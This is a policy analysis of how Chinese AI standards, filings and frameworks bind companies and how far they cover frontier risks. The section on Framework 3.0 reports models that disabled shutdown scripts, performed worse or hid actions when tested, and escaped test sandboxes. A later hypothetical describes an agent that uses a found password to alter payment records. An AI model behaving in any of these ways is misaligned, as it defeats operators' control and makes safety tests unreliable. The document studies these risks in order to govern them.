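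The method is also poorly suited to frontier safety. It measures what a model says in response to a set of questions. A model that could find and exploit software flaws might still pass easily, because the standard does not require testing for that ability. The standard also does not require testing what the model can do if a user gets around its safeguards.

TC260-003 mentioned frontier risks. It told providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. But this passage was in Chapter 4, and the assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8, so a company could file a complete report without testing for any of these dangers. GB/T 45654-2025 leaves the passage out.

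Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, also conclude that Chinese AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems. They see the numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654-2025 as a sign that regulators are willing to set safety standards based on models' capabilities. The thresholds show that regulators will use numerical pass marks for AI models, but they are weaker evidence that regulators will set standards for capabilities, because they apply to the content of training data and answers.

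### An industry standard behind a telecom permit

MIIT's licensing of telecom equipment shows how an industry standard can bind companies. Article 53 of the State Council's Telecommunications Regulations requires equipment on public networks to meet state standards and have a network access licence. WeChat's *Network Access License for Telecommunications Equipment* reproduces the article.

Article 5 of the 2001 Measures for the Administration of Network Access of Telecommunications Equipment, issued by MIIT's predecessor, the Ministry of Information Industry, requires equipment to meet national standards, telecom industry standards and the ministry's own rules. The manufacturer must submit either a test report from an authorised laboratory or a product certificate. Without a permit, nobody may connect the equipment to the public network or sell it in China. Selling terminal equipment such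 as phones without a permit can bring a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), but losing access to the market would cost a large manufacturer far more. China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Network Access of Telecommunications Equipment (2014)* (2020) lists the amended measures as valid.

In April 2013, MIIT applied this system to smartphone security through a notice (translated in DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Strengthening the Management of Mobile Smart Terminals’ Network Access*, 2014). From 1 November 2013, smartphones had to meet the basic requirements of telecom industry standards on terminal security to get a permit, and laboratories had to test them against those standards.

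The notice does not cite a standard by number, but two weeks later MIIT issued YD/T 2407-2013, *Technical requirements for security capability of smart mobile terminal*, which took effect on the same day as the notice. The shared date and subject strongly suggest that MIIT meant manufacturers to follow this standard. Because it was a recommended standard, MIIT appears to have made compliance with a voluntary standard a condition for selling a phone.

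*81项通信行业标准名称及主要内容*, a list of telecom industry standards, shows that MIIT has since replaced the standard with a 2021 version. The new version divides phones' security capabilities into levels and covers hardware, operating systems, apps and user data. Laboratories still use YD standards alongside national ones when they test equipment for permits, according to *China*, a guide by the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

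Manufacturers still need the permit when no national or industry standard covers their equipment yet. Under Article 13 of the measures, a laboratory tests such equipment against international standards or the manufacturer's own. The ministry can then allow a trial on the network, and the manufacturer applies for a normal permit once a national or industry standard is available. SESEC described the same arrangement in 2020.

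SAMR now bars ministries from creating licences through industry standards, but a State Council regulation, not an industry standard, creates the telecom permit. A ministry rule then refers to the industry standards, which supply the technical test.

### Citation in laws and regulations

The telecom measures also use citation. Article 5 refers to telecom industry standards as a group, without naming any, so MIIT can change what manufacturers have to do by issuing a new YD/T standard, without amending the measures. Citing one numbered and dated standard would give companies more certainty, but officials would have to update the citation each time the standard changed.

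A law can cite national standards without making the voluntary ones binding. New America's *New Draft Rules for 'Critical Network Equipment Security Testing' in China* (2019) translates Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law (as then numbered) as requiring critical network equipment and specialised security products to follow "national standards and mandatory requirements" and pass certification or inspection before sale. The Chinese text is narrower. It refers to the mandatory requirements in the relevant national standards, so it does not oblige companies to follow a purely recommended standard.

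### Certification

A company may have to follow a voluntary standard if it needs a certificate based on that standard for another purpose. GB/T 46068-2025, for example, sets requirements for certifying companies that transfer personal data across borders. CCSA (2025) reported that it was China's first national standard on managing the security of such transfers and would take effect on 1 March 2026. A Chinese certification centre led the drafting.

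The Personal Information Protection Law allows certification as one legal route for sending personal data abroad, and a company that chooses it has to meet the requirements in GB/T 46068-2025. But many companies can sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient instead, so the standard puts less pressure on them than the filing test puts on AI developers.

A certificate or label puts even less pressure on companies when they can sell without it. In April 2026, CAC, MIIT and the police ministry issued the Measures for the Administration of Cybersecurity Labels for products that connect to the internet. The regulators choose the national standard or technical document for each type of product, but manufacturers decide whether to take part. The measures encourage consumers to prefer labelled products. If few consumers prefer them, manufacturers will have little reason to meet the standards.

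### Contracts and government procurement

Customers can write a voluntary standard into a contract and refuse to pay if the supplier doesn't meet it. They may also pass on requirements from a standard they follow themselves. Under GB/T 45654-2025, AI developers may use purchased training data only if they have a valid contract and the seller provides commitments about the data's source, quality and safety. A data seller may not have to file anything with CAC itself, but it must give these commitments to supply developers that do.

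The filing has a similar effect on companies that sell access to their models. Their customers can use the simpler registration for an app only if it runs on a filed model. A developer could therefore have a commercial reason to file even if it did not plan to offer its own chatbot.

Government departments could make GB/T 45654-2025 binding on a supplier by requiring it in a tender, because the winning company would then be contractually obliged to comply. Chinese guidelines translated by CSET offer government departments that deploy large AI models "a work orientation and basic reference". Such guidance might encourage officials to require particular standards, but it is weaker evidence of a binding duty than an actual tender condition.

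### Use by courts as a measure of due care

Courts can use a standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for generating images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court found that the company had not met its duty of care because it had no proper complaint channel, did not warn users about infringement and did not clearly label its images.

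The court relied on the Interim Measures and other regulations, so the judgment is not an example of a voluntary standard becoming binding. TC260-003 came out later that month. GB/T 45654-2025 now requires all three precautions: a complaint channel, a warning in the user agreement about intellectual property risks, and labels on generated content. In a similar case today, a claimant could cite the standard as evidence of what a careful company does.

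This would put less pressure on developers than the filing. A court looks at the standard only after someone has suffered harm and sued, and it can decide that other precautions were good enough. For some frontier risks, such as loss of control over a model, the lawsuit might come far too late.

### What gives a standard its force

In both the AI filing and the telecom permit, a regulator controls entry to the market, and companies know which documents it will use. CAC can stop a chatbot from launching, and MIIT can stop a phone from being sold. A company has to show that it meets the requirements before it can earn money from the product, so the regulator does not have to search the market for violations or punish companies for ignoring the standard itself.

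The cybersecurity label does not control market entry in this way. Regulators choose the standards for it, but manufacturers can sell their products without it. A standard's legal status is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure it puts on companies. TC260-003 was not formally a standard, but it mattered more to a developer launching a chatbot than most recommended national standards did.

Control over entry works best for requirements that the regulator can check. CAC can put questions to a chatbot and count the refusals, but checking how a developer collected and filtered its training data is much harder. GB/T 45654-2025 calls for checking a random sample of at least 4,000 training items for personal information. The developer needs the person's consent or another legal ground for any that is found. Models learn from vast amounts of text, so the sample covers a tiny part of the data,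 and officials depend largely on the developer's own records.

CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the fierce competition and rapid model releases in China's AI industry. Its introduction to the translation highlights the detailed requirements on personal information and copyrighted works in training data. Developers under pressure to release a model quickly may focus on the question tests and treat the data requirements as paperwork. They could also skip new assessments after updating a model, because the standard does not define which updates are important enough to require one.

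## Which frontier-safety standards are planned, and at what level?

Two Chinese committees plan standards relevant to frontier safety. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, plans work on loss of control, alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) and guardrails (safeguards that check or block what a model does). MIIT/TC1, the industry ministry's AI committee, plans industry standards on interpretability (explaining how a model arrives at its outputs), risk classification, agents and risk governance. Most of these standards would be voluntary. TC260 is also preparing two mandatory standards, on AI agents and AI companions, but these mainly cover everyday security and user protection.

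Both plans date from early 2025. Since then, TC260 has written in growing detail about the danger of AI escaping human control, while its AI safety working group has prioritized standards on agents, data and the grading of applications.

### The two roadmaps of early 2025

TC260 published its draft AI Safety Standards System (V1.0) in January 2025 and took comments until 21 February. The draft is an overview of standards and has no requirements of its own for companies to comply with. According to SESEC, it covers three kinds of risk that arise inside AI (from models and algorithms, data, and systems) and four that arise when people use it (network, physical, cognitive and ethical). An annex shows how the standards correspond to TC260's September 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework.

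Concordia AI said the draft maps 24 current and future standards. By SESEC's count, TC260 had published 12 recommended national standards, one technical document and three implementation guidelines on AI security, and was working on one mandatory national standard, six recommended ones and one more guideline. These also add up to 24. If they are the same documents, all 24 were finished or being drafted, and the new standards on severe risks did not yet have a drafting project.

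Concordia AI found that the draft covered several frontier-safety subjects. Work on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks was furthest along, with some standards approved and others in development. TC260 also indicated plans for new standards on loss of control, alignment, test benchmarks, risk assessment, agents, guardrails and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. One proposal, the "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide", was specifically about loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was drafting it.

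A topic on the map can lead to anything from a mandatory national standard to an implementation guideline. The word "guide" in the guardrails proposal suggests that it would advise developers on how to build guardrails but not require them to do so.

MIIT/TC1 released its own draft guide on 27 March 2025. It covered seven areas: governance capabilities, infrastructure security, cybersecurity, data security, algorithm and model security, application security, and the use of AI for security. The committee planned to complete the standards in two to three years, or between March 2027 and March 2028 if the period runs from the draft's release.

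Concordia AI wrote that several of the ministry's planned standards "touch on" frontier safety, but the same topics could also cover more ordinary concerns. A standard on interpretability might help testers detect whether a well-behaved model is concealing something, or it might only cover how banks explain loan decisions. Risk classification could identify capabilities that are too dangerous to release, or it could just categorize business applications. A standard on agents might require a reliable off switch or better password management. The list of topics is weak evidence about what developers will have to do, because that depends on the clauses the drafters write.

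### How promising was the ministry's timetable?

In an April 2025 assessment of the ministry's plan, Concordia AI noted that MIIT's committee "focuses on subordinate industry standards", but it considered the detailed roadmap and short timetable "a promising signal of commitment to implementation".

The lower rank of industry standards matters little to developers, although "subordinate" is accurate because a national standard on the same subject takes precedence. Of the 24 documents in SESEC's count, 18 were recommended national standards, which are as voluntary as industry standards. TC260's documents carry more weight mainly because CAC uses them in the chatbot filing, and an MIIT standard could matter as much if CAC used it there too. Even a national standard on loss of control would have little effect if no regulator tested for it.

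The lower rank is a bigger problem for MIIT itself. Both committees plan standards on agents, and even a planned national standard can block an industry one, so each new TC260 project on agents could leave MIIT fewer agent topics on which to set standards.

The timetable is harder to judge. A plan with dates is better evidence of intent than one without, because outsiders can check whether the committee met them. But MIIT approves its own industry standards, so promising a voluntary text within three years commits it to little. The schedule isn't especially short either, since SAC gave the mandatory standard on agents only 18 months.

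Concordia AI's optimism about implementation looks reasonable so far if implementation means the committee finishing the standards on its roadmap. MIIT approved YD/T 7173-2026, on AI risk management, about 16 months after the draft guide. The rest of the ministry's programme is not due until 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to say that the committee has missed its target. The timetable is not evidence of whether developers will implement the standards by changing how they build and test models.

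### Three editions of the safety framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a higher-level document than the standards plans. It classifies the risks of AI and recommends technical and organisational responses. TC260 published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international cooperation on AI, and has published a new edition every September since.

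The three editions are neither binding nor standards, but they matter because TC260 drafts standards to carry them out and CAC guides the work. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treated the second edition as a "standards roadmap" and saw in it a growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

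Loss of control was in the framework from the start. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, summarises the 2024 edition's scenario, in which future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* also drew attention to the frontier risks in that edition. Framework 2.0 developed the idea further, though China Briefing credits that later edition with adding loss of control to the committee's risk mapping.

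TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It kept the structure of the first edition but classified risks more finely and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In the revised scenario, AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it acquires resources and seeks power. TC260 also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a governance principle. An expert commentary on CAC's website later said this principle was about risks to human survival and development, The Straits Times reported.

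### What Framework 3.0 adds

TC260, a standards committee, issued the third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026 under CAC's guidance. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology centre among the bodies that helped write it. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes the framework to "the Chinese government", which makes it sound more like a government order than it is.

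The biggest change in the new edition concerns agents. It has separate risk categories for agents and for robots, and a nine-page appendix on managing agent risks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so what an agent does online can now cause harm in the physical world (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

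The treatment of loss of control is also more concrete. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists, among the risks of models themselves, that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A text box describes cases reported by the industry:

- Models that were told to stop disabled or rewrote the shutdown script and continued with their tasks.
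- Models that noticed they were in a test deliberately performed worse or covered up what they had done.
- Models trying to improve their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and intruded into real outside systems.

The box does not name any developer. The Straits Times reported a similar case from August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. So Chinese regulators can no longer treat this as a problem only for American laboratories.

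TC260 concludes from these cases that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests less reliable. The tests in GB/T 45654-2025, the standard behind the chatbot filing, count acceptable answers and refusals, so a model that recognises the test could pass without being safe. A useful frontier standard would have to tell testers how to detect or prevent this.

In the preface, TC260 also says that AI may speed up its own development. It sees signs that models are beginning to improve themselves recursively, with each improvement helping to produce the next, and calls for vigilance about whether people can still foresee and control the direction of progress. Elsewhere it discusses agents that launch cyberattacks of their own accord while pursuing a legitimate task.

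On catastrophic risk, the opening principles call for "actively" studying norms on which there could be consensus, and for timely measures against risks to human survival and development. Studying norms comes well before drafting a standard with a test and a pass mark, and the wording doesn't specify which body would do either. The principle on loss of control goes further, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keep AI under human control at all times. President Xi Jinping had used almost the same words in July, when he said AI should "always remain under human control".

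Under the framework, government departments are to improve the rules and the standards system and strengthen monitoring, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies are to build safety into every stage of a product, from design to retirement. TC260 also wants China to align its technical standards with those of other countries through international bodies, including the World AI Cooperation Organization.

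Wen argued that the framework can influence companies even though it is not mandatory, because regulators can judge companies against it when supervising them, and companies that follow it can earn users' trust. The argument about regulators is plausible for requirements that an official can check, such as having an emergency plan. It is weaker for a broad aim like keeping AI under human control, since a company and a regulator could disagree about what satisfies it.

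### From framework to standard

An idea from the framework can become a draft standard fairly quickly. TC260 introduced its principles for grading risks in September 2025, and by July 2026 it had a draft national standard on grading AI applications. According to China Briefing, the draft has five levels, from low to "extraordinarily major", and an application's overall grade is the strictest level that applies. The draft's appendix covers risks to computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics.

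This draft could cover loss-of-control risks, because its appendix includes "derivative" risks and TC260 uses the same term in Framework 3.0 for AI that escapes human control. But the draft grades applications, so a developer still testing a powerful model internally may have nothing to grade. Framework 3.0 calls for grading by level of intelligence as well as by setting and scale of use, which would give drafters a reason to set stricter requirements for the most capable models.

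Other parts of the framework have not carried over in the same way. One week after Framework 2.0, TC260 released a practice guideline on classifying, grading and handling AI security incidents. It does not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, though it would have been a natural place to explain what a developer should do if it loses control of a model.

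The Standards System formally links the risks in the framework to the standards that TC260 plans to write. The January 2025 draft matches the first edition of the framework, and TC260 has published two further editions since. In spring 2026, AI Safety in China noted that the committee had not yet updated the system to match Framework 2.0, and suggested that a revision might be among the first tasks of WG9, TC260's AI safety working group. TC260 has apparently not published a revision since. Until it does, it is hard to tell which planned standard, if any, is supposed to deal with models that deceive their testers or resist being shut down.

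### WG9's programme for 2026

TC260 published its priorities for AI safety on 4 April 2026:

1. classifying and grading the security of AI applications
2. assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities
3. the security of human-like interactive services, such as AI companions
4. agent safety
5. safety guardrails
6. data security and personal information

Guardrails and agent safety are the items on this list closest to frontier safety. The list does not name loss of control or alignment, which the 2025 plan listed separately. WG9 could still work on them under guardrails or agents, but a developer reading the list would mainly prepare for requirements on data, permissions and user protection.

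The group first met during TC260's standards week in Zhuhai, which ran from 31 March to 3 April. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that the group discussed eight new project proposals and five standards already in development. WG9 had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. Concordia AI, which reports on WG9's work, has since joined.

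Two of the projects were for mandatory standards, one on agents and the other on AI companions. The agent project includes emergency shutdown and human intervention in high-risk operations, along with more ordinary controls on identity, permissions and data. The companion project covers issues such as emotional over-reliance, privacy and child protection.

More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the second meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. They discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). At the third meeting, on 18 July at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, WG9 discussed important national standards and security requirements for AI in several industries. 新浪网's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reported that standards in six areas would soon go out for public comment. The industry focus suggests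 that much of this work is about deploying AI safely in ordinary settings.

A 90-page TC260 report on agents gives a better idea of which standards could follow. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats. Most are near-term problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommends limiting agents' autonomy and giving people ways to intervene, which would help against loss of control too.

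The committee proposes eight new standards in the report and wants to prioritise six of them over the next one to two years. A basic security framework for agents comes first. The others include standards on testing agents, connecting them to each other, having several work together, and classifying their applications. The stated concern for now is security, but multi-agent standards could become important for frontier safety because a group of agents can do things that tests of a single agent would not reveal.

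Guardrails are a priority for WG9, but public accounts of its work have given them less attention. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data and technology centre, said that guardrails still lacked regular professional testing, according to 央广网. This suggests that a guardrails standard would fill a gap CAC recognises, and that China did not yet have an established way of checking whether guardrails work.

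The official plans may soon broaden. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of November reports from Bloomberg and others, describes preparations for a wide set of safety standards, which it presents as partly a response to the possibility of AI escaping human control. Standards for the development stage would matter because the chatbot filing does not apply to models that a developer uses only internally. But the summary does not give the number of standards or a timetable, so it adds little that developers can use for planning.

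Another group of planned standards would support a rule on ethics review that MIIT and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026. Under the rule, companies, universities and research institutes must set up committees to review AI projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. Concordia AI reports that CAICT and CESI, two institutes linked to MIIT, plan standards on assessing ethical risks, running the committees and training reviewers. These would be relevant to frontier safety if reviewers had to consider dangerous capabilities before a developer trained a model, but they could just as well focus on privacy, fairness and consent.

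### The planned standards and the risks they address

The table groups the plans by how directly they concern severe risks. "National document" means the plan could lead to a national standard, a technical document or a guideline.

| Planned standard | Drafting body | Level | Status in December 2026 | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Names a severe risk** | | | | |
| Loss of control | TC260 | National document | In the 2025 plan; not named among the 2026 priorities | Loss of control |
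| Alignment | TC260 | National document | In the 2025 plan; not named among the 2026 priorities | Models that act against people's intentions |
| AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide | TC260 | National document | In the 2025 plan; guardrails are a 2026 priority | Loss of control |
| Misuse of AI for cyberattacks | TC260 | National document | Some approved and others in drafting by early 2025 | Help with cyberattacks |
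| **Could cover a severe risk** | | | | |
| Basic security of agent applications | TC260 (WG9) | Mandatory national standard | In preparation, on an 18-month schedule from June 2026 | Loss of control, in part: human intervention and shutdown |
| Security framework for agents | TC260 | National standard | In drafting since at least spring 2026 | Loss of control, if it limits autonomy |
| Testing, connection, cooperation and classification of agents | TC260 | National document | Proposed in 2026 for the next one to two years | Loss of control, depending on the tests |
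| Grading of AI applications | TC260 (WG9) | National standard | Draft reported in July 2026 | Possibly loss of control, as a derivative risk |
| Interpretability | MIIT/TC1 | Industry standard | Planned for 2027–28 | Possibly hidden or deceptive behaviour |
| Risk classification | MIIT/TC1 | Industry standard | Planned for 2027–28 | Possibly dangerous capabilities |
| Safety of agent applications | MIIT/TC1 | Industry standard | Planned for 2027–28; an industry standard on a protocol that connects agents to tools is in drafting | Possibly loss of control |
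| Risk governance | MIIT/TC1 | Industry standard | Planned for 2027–28; YD/T 7173-2026, on risk management, in force since 1 November 2026 | Depends on which risks a company has to assess |
| **Ordinary security and user protection** | | | | |
| Basic security of AI companions | TC260 (WG9) | Mandatory national standard | In preparation; WG9's leaders expect approval in April 2027 | None |
| Maturity of AI security capabilities | TC260 | National document | A 2026 priority | None named |
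| Data processing by agents; personal information of AI users | TC260 (WG8, its data security group) | National standards | Proposed in spring 2026 | None |

The four subjects explicitly about a severe risk come from TC260's 2025 plan, and three had no confirmed drafting project at the time. Only the mandatory standards on agents and companions have firm dates. The companion standard will be binding on all the companies it covers, but it has little to do with frontier safety. The guardrails guide may never become binding.

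The phrase "human control" can also mislead, because it appears in guidelines that create no new rules. TC260 published these ethics guidelines for AI applications, TC260-005, on 19 May 2026. Human control is one of their nine principles and also a minimum requirement, according to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026). SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* describes them as a voluntary reference on matters such as personal information, automated decisions and intellectual property.

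In an ordinary application, human control may mean that an employee approves a payment before an agent sends it. This is useful, but it assumes that the agent waits for approval and honestly reports what it is about to do. Loss of control in the frontier sense begins when that assumption fails. A standard that addressed it would have to require tests in which a model has both the opportunity and a reason to get around its operator, and specify what the developer must do if the model tries. Joint guidelines on agents that CAC issued in May 2026 come somewhat closer, because they identify "operational loss of control" as a risk and ask developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

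Biological and chemical weapons are the clearest omission. Concordia AI's summary of the 2025 roadmaps includes cyberattacks but no planned standard on these weapons, and TC260's priorities for 2026 do not name them. TC260-003, the 2024 technical document on chatbots, did mention them. A general standard on risk assessment or test benchmarks could cover them, but only if the drafters included questions or experiments that measure how much a model would help someone make such a weapon.

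## What has the industry ministry's AI committee issued so far?

MIIT/TC1, the industry ministry's AI committee, has one finished standard that deals directly with managing AI risk, YD/T 7173-2026, which has been in force since 1 November 2026. It sets out how companies can find, grade and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The reported examples of its top risk grade involve harm to organisations, such as a halt to key business, and do not include mass casualties or a model escaping human control. Most of the other AI standards that MIIT is known to have approved in 2026 cover datasets, platforms and training methods. A project on security for the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to outside tools, is at an early stage.

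### The risk management standard

The title of YD/T 7173-2026 translates roughly as "Artificial intelligence – Safety governance – Capability requirements for system risk management". CAICT, which led the drafting, published an explanation of the standard on 11 August 2026. 宋, who covered the explanation for Yicai, describes YD/T 7173-2026 as the first industry standard on AI risk management aimed at industry.

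The standard is for organisations that develop AI and those that use it, so a laboratory training a large model and a bank buying a chatbot can both follow it. This makes it widely usable, but the drafters had to write requirements that suit both, and most banks don't need to test whether a model can design a pathogen.

CAICT had been working towards such a text for some time. Its 2024 report on AI risk governance, *人工智能风险治理报告*, proposed a sequence of system governance, risk identification, risk assessment and risk response, and the standard uses much the same method. In January 2026, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* argued that companies needed a comprehensive framework because AI risks take more varied forms than ordinary cybersecurity risks, are harder to test for, and do not fit existing management systems. CAICT thus seems to have started from a management problem that many companies share rather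 than from a particular dangerous capability.

### Organisation, process and protection

The requirements fall into three groups. The first covers how a company organises itself, which in a risk management standard normally means deciding who is responsible for AI risk and who can halt a project. The second covers how the company handles risks throughout a system's life, from data processing and model building to testing and deployment. The third covers protecting the system against risks.

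For the process, CAICT offers companies a set of tools: a table of assessment methods, a checklist for identifying risks, and two kinds of report, one on the assessment and one on the response. The checklist divides each category of risk into specific sources and matches them with the abilities a company needs to control them. Under the safety of application services, for example, the sources include:

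- failing to tell the people concerned what a model can and cannot do
- letting unlabelled false information from a model spread widely
- processing personal information without consent

The departments that develop or use the system analyse each risk they have identified and grade it as low, medium, high or severe, according to its impact. In 宋's examples, a risk is low if it would cause limited financial loss or some reputational damage to the organisation or to other organisations. It is severe if it would stop an organisation's key business, leak its key data, cause it grave financial loss or ruin its reputation.

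The standard also has a separate term, *yinhuan* (roughly "hidden danger"), for unacceptable risks, which it classes as major, moderate or general. A company therefore has to judge both how much harm a risk could do and whether the risk is acceptable. The second judgement matters more for safety, because a severe grade by itself does not stop a project. A standard for frontier models would need to set some limits on acceptable risk in advance, so that a developer under commercial pressure could not simply decide that a risk was acceptable.

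### The eight properties

For protection, the standard lists eight properties an AI system should have: reliability, controllability, safety, fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy protection and accountability. Controllability generally means that people can direct, interrupt and correct a system. Accountability means that someone can establish what the system did and who is responsible for it.

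宋 reports specific measures for three of the eight. For reliability, a system needs a "value alignment" mechanism that reduces harmful or inappropriate output and keeps results in line with the intended goals and ethical norms. For transparency, it needs visible and hidden labels or watermarks on generated content, so that people do not mistake it for something else. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 already requires public AI services to label such content, so this measure probably changes little for them.

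The accountability measure is more demanding. It requires companies to introduce independent audits of how the system runs and what results it produces, and to provide a channel for outside supervision. An independent auditor might notice that a model behaves well in tests but differently in use, which its developers could miss or prefer not to report. But "independent" could also mean another department of the same company, and an auditor who sees only logs and outputs would learn little about the model's capabilities.

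The alignment measure in the standard, as reported, is mainly about a model's output. Frontier safety research uses "alignment" more broadly, to include whether a model pursues goals of its own when it is not being monitored. A developer could plausibly meet the standard's measure with the training and content filters that most commercial chatbots already have.

### An agent that exceeds its permissions

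Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to match suppliers' invoices with deliveries. The agent has permission to read the payment system but not to change anything in it. One night it finds an administrator's password in an old email, logs in and alters 40 payment records to clear its backlog. Under the standard, the company might handle the case like this:

1. The department that runs the agent identifies the source of the risk, which is that the agent can obtain and use permissions nobody gave it. The matching control would probably come under controllability.
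2. The department grades the risk by its impact. If the changes led to a few duplicate payments, the risk might be low. If they could stop all payments to suppliers for a week, it would be severe.
3. The company decides whether it can accept the risk. If not, it records a hidden danger and assigns it to one of the three classes.
4. The company responds. It could change the password, keep credentials out of the agent's reach, require an employee to approve every change to a payment, and add a way to stop the agent at once.
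5. The company writes up the assessment and the response, and keeps the logs so that an auditor can check whether the new controls work.

This would be useful because many companies that deploy agents may have no fixed procedure for such an incident, and the written record would help the next team that wants to use the same agent.

The grade, however, depends more on the consequences for the business than on what the agent did. Suppose the same agent had used the password in a test environment with invented payment records. Nobody would have lost money, so a department that looked only at actual losses could grade the risk as low. The test result would be just as alarming for frontier safety, because it shows that the agent will break a restriction to finish its task. A careful assessor would ask what could happen if the agent did this with more powerful access, but the reported examples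 of the grades do not prompt assessors to ask this.

### Severe risks to the public

The reported criteria for the top grade all concern an organisation's business, data, property and reputation. None refers to deaths, critical infrastructure or harm across society. These criteria come from a single news report, and the full text may contain others. But CAICT's publicity for the standard also concentrates on preventing accidents in companies. 宋 lists agents getting out of control among the problems that have emerged in recent years, alongside false output, biased algorithms and privacy leaks, without describing a test for it.

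A frontier risk could still reach the top grade indirectly. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would ruin its developer's reputation, so the developer could grade the risk as severe. But a long outage at a payments company would get the same grade, and with no higher grade for catastrophes, the scale gives a developer no reason to treat the weapon risk more strictly. By comparison, TC260's draft on grading AI applications goes up to "extraordinarily major" and covers risks to the physical world.

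The focus on organisations also affects incentives. A company already has good reasons to protect its own data and keep its business running, and the standard mostly helps it do so more systematically. It has less reason to prevent harm to the public, because much of that harm falls on people who are neither its owners nor its customers. A company that grades its own risks will tend to underestimate this harm unless the criteria require it to include people outside the business.

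Starting with ordinary business harm may still make sense, because companies are more likely to follow a voluntary standard if it solves a problem they recognise. Once they have people responsible for AI risk, a grading procedure and audits, MIIT could add stricter requirements on dangerous capabilities in a later revision without every company having to create a new institution. Someone would still have to do the hardest part, which is writing tests for deception, cyberattacks or help with weapons and deciding which results should stop a release.

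### In force since November

YD/T 7173-2026 has been in effect since 1 November. Companies can declare that they follow it, write it into contracts or be assessed against it. Its "requirements" are conditions a company must meet before it can claim to follow the standard. The legal duties of a developer that has made no such commitment have not changed since October. 宋 reports no penalty, licence or filing connected with the standard.

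CAICT plans to encourage its use through pilots, with finance and health care as the first examples. It wants to collect experience that other companies can copy, and then help particular industries manage AI risk. Such promotion has been part of the committee's job from the start. MIIT's founding plan called for working with industry alliances, leading companies and local governments on training along the whole AI supply chain, to guide companies towards meeting the committee's standards.

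Finance looks like a good place to begin, because the financial regulator already wants banks and insurers to manage AI risk. In June 2026, the National Financial Regulatory Administration issued guidance on the safe development and use of AI in banking and insurance, with 32 measures on subjects such as governance structures, data and risk management. The guidance came out a month before MIIT approved YD/T 7173-2026, so it is unlikely to require the standard. But a bank that has to show its regulator a system for managing AI risk could adopt the one in the standard. If supervisors came to expect this, banks could face some pressure to follow the standard even if its status didn't change.

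Health care would be a harder test of the risk grades. When an AI system misreads a scan, the patient is harmed, but the hospital may lose neither money nor reputation if nobody notices. A hospital that graded this risk only by harm to organisations could rate it far too low. The pilot might give CAICT a reason to add harm to individuals to the grading criteria, if the full text does not already include it.

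Neither pilot would tell CAICT much about frontier safety, because banks and hospitals mostly use models that other companies built. They cannot inspect how a developer trained a model or change what it is capable of. A pilot with a leading developer, which CAICT's reported plans do not include, would be more informative, especially if the developer applied the standard to a model before release.

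### The committee's wider output

MIIT/TC1's founding plan lists safety governance as one of five areas of work, alongside basic terms and test methods, supporting hardware and data, models, and operations. Safety governance includes identifying and preventing risks, as well as ethics, data security and information security. The plan gives priority to standards for large models and for industry's most urgent needs.

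The committee's 41 members at its launch were the people who sat on it, while the more than 800 member organisations that SESEC reported a year later can contribute to its work, much of which takes place in eight working groups. The committee also works with the China Communications Standards Association's AI committee, which was founded in 2018. According to SESEC, the older body does preparatory research across industries such as telecoms, finance and cars, while MIIT/TC1 writes and revises the ministry's standards.

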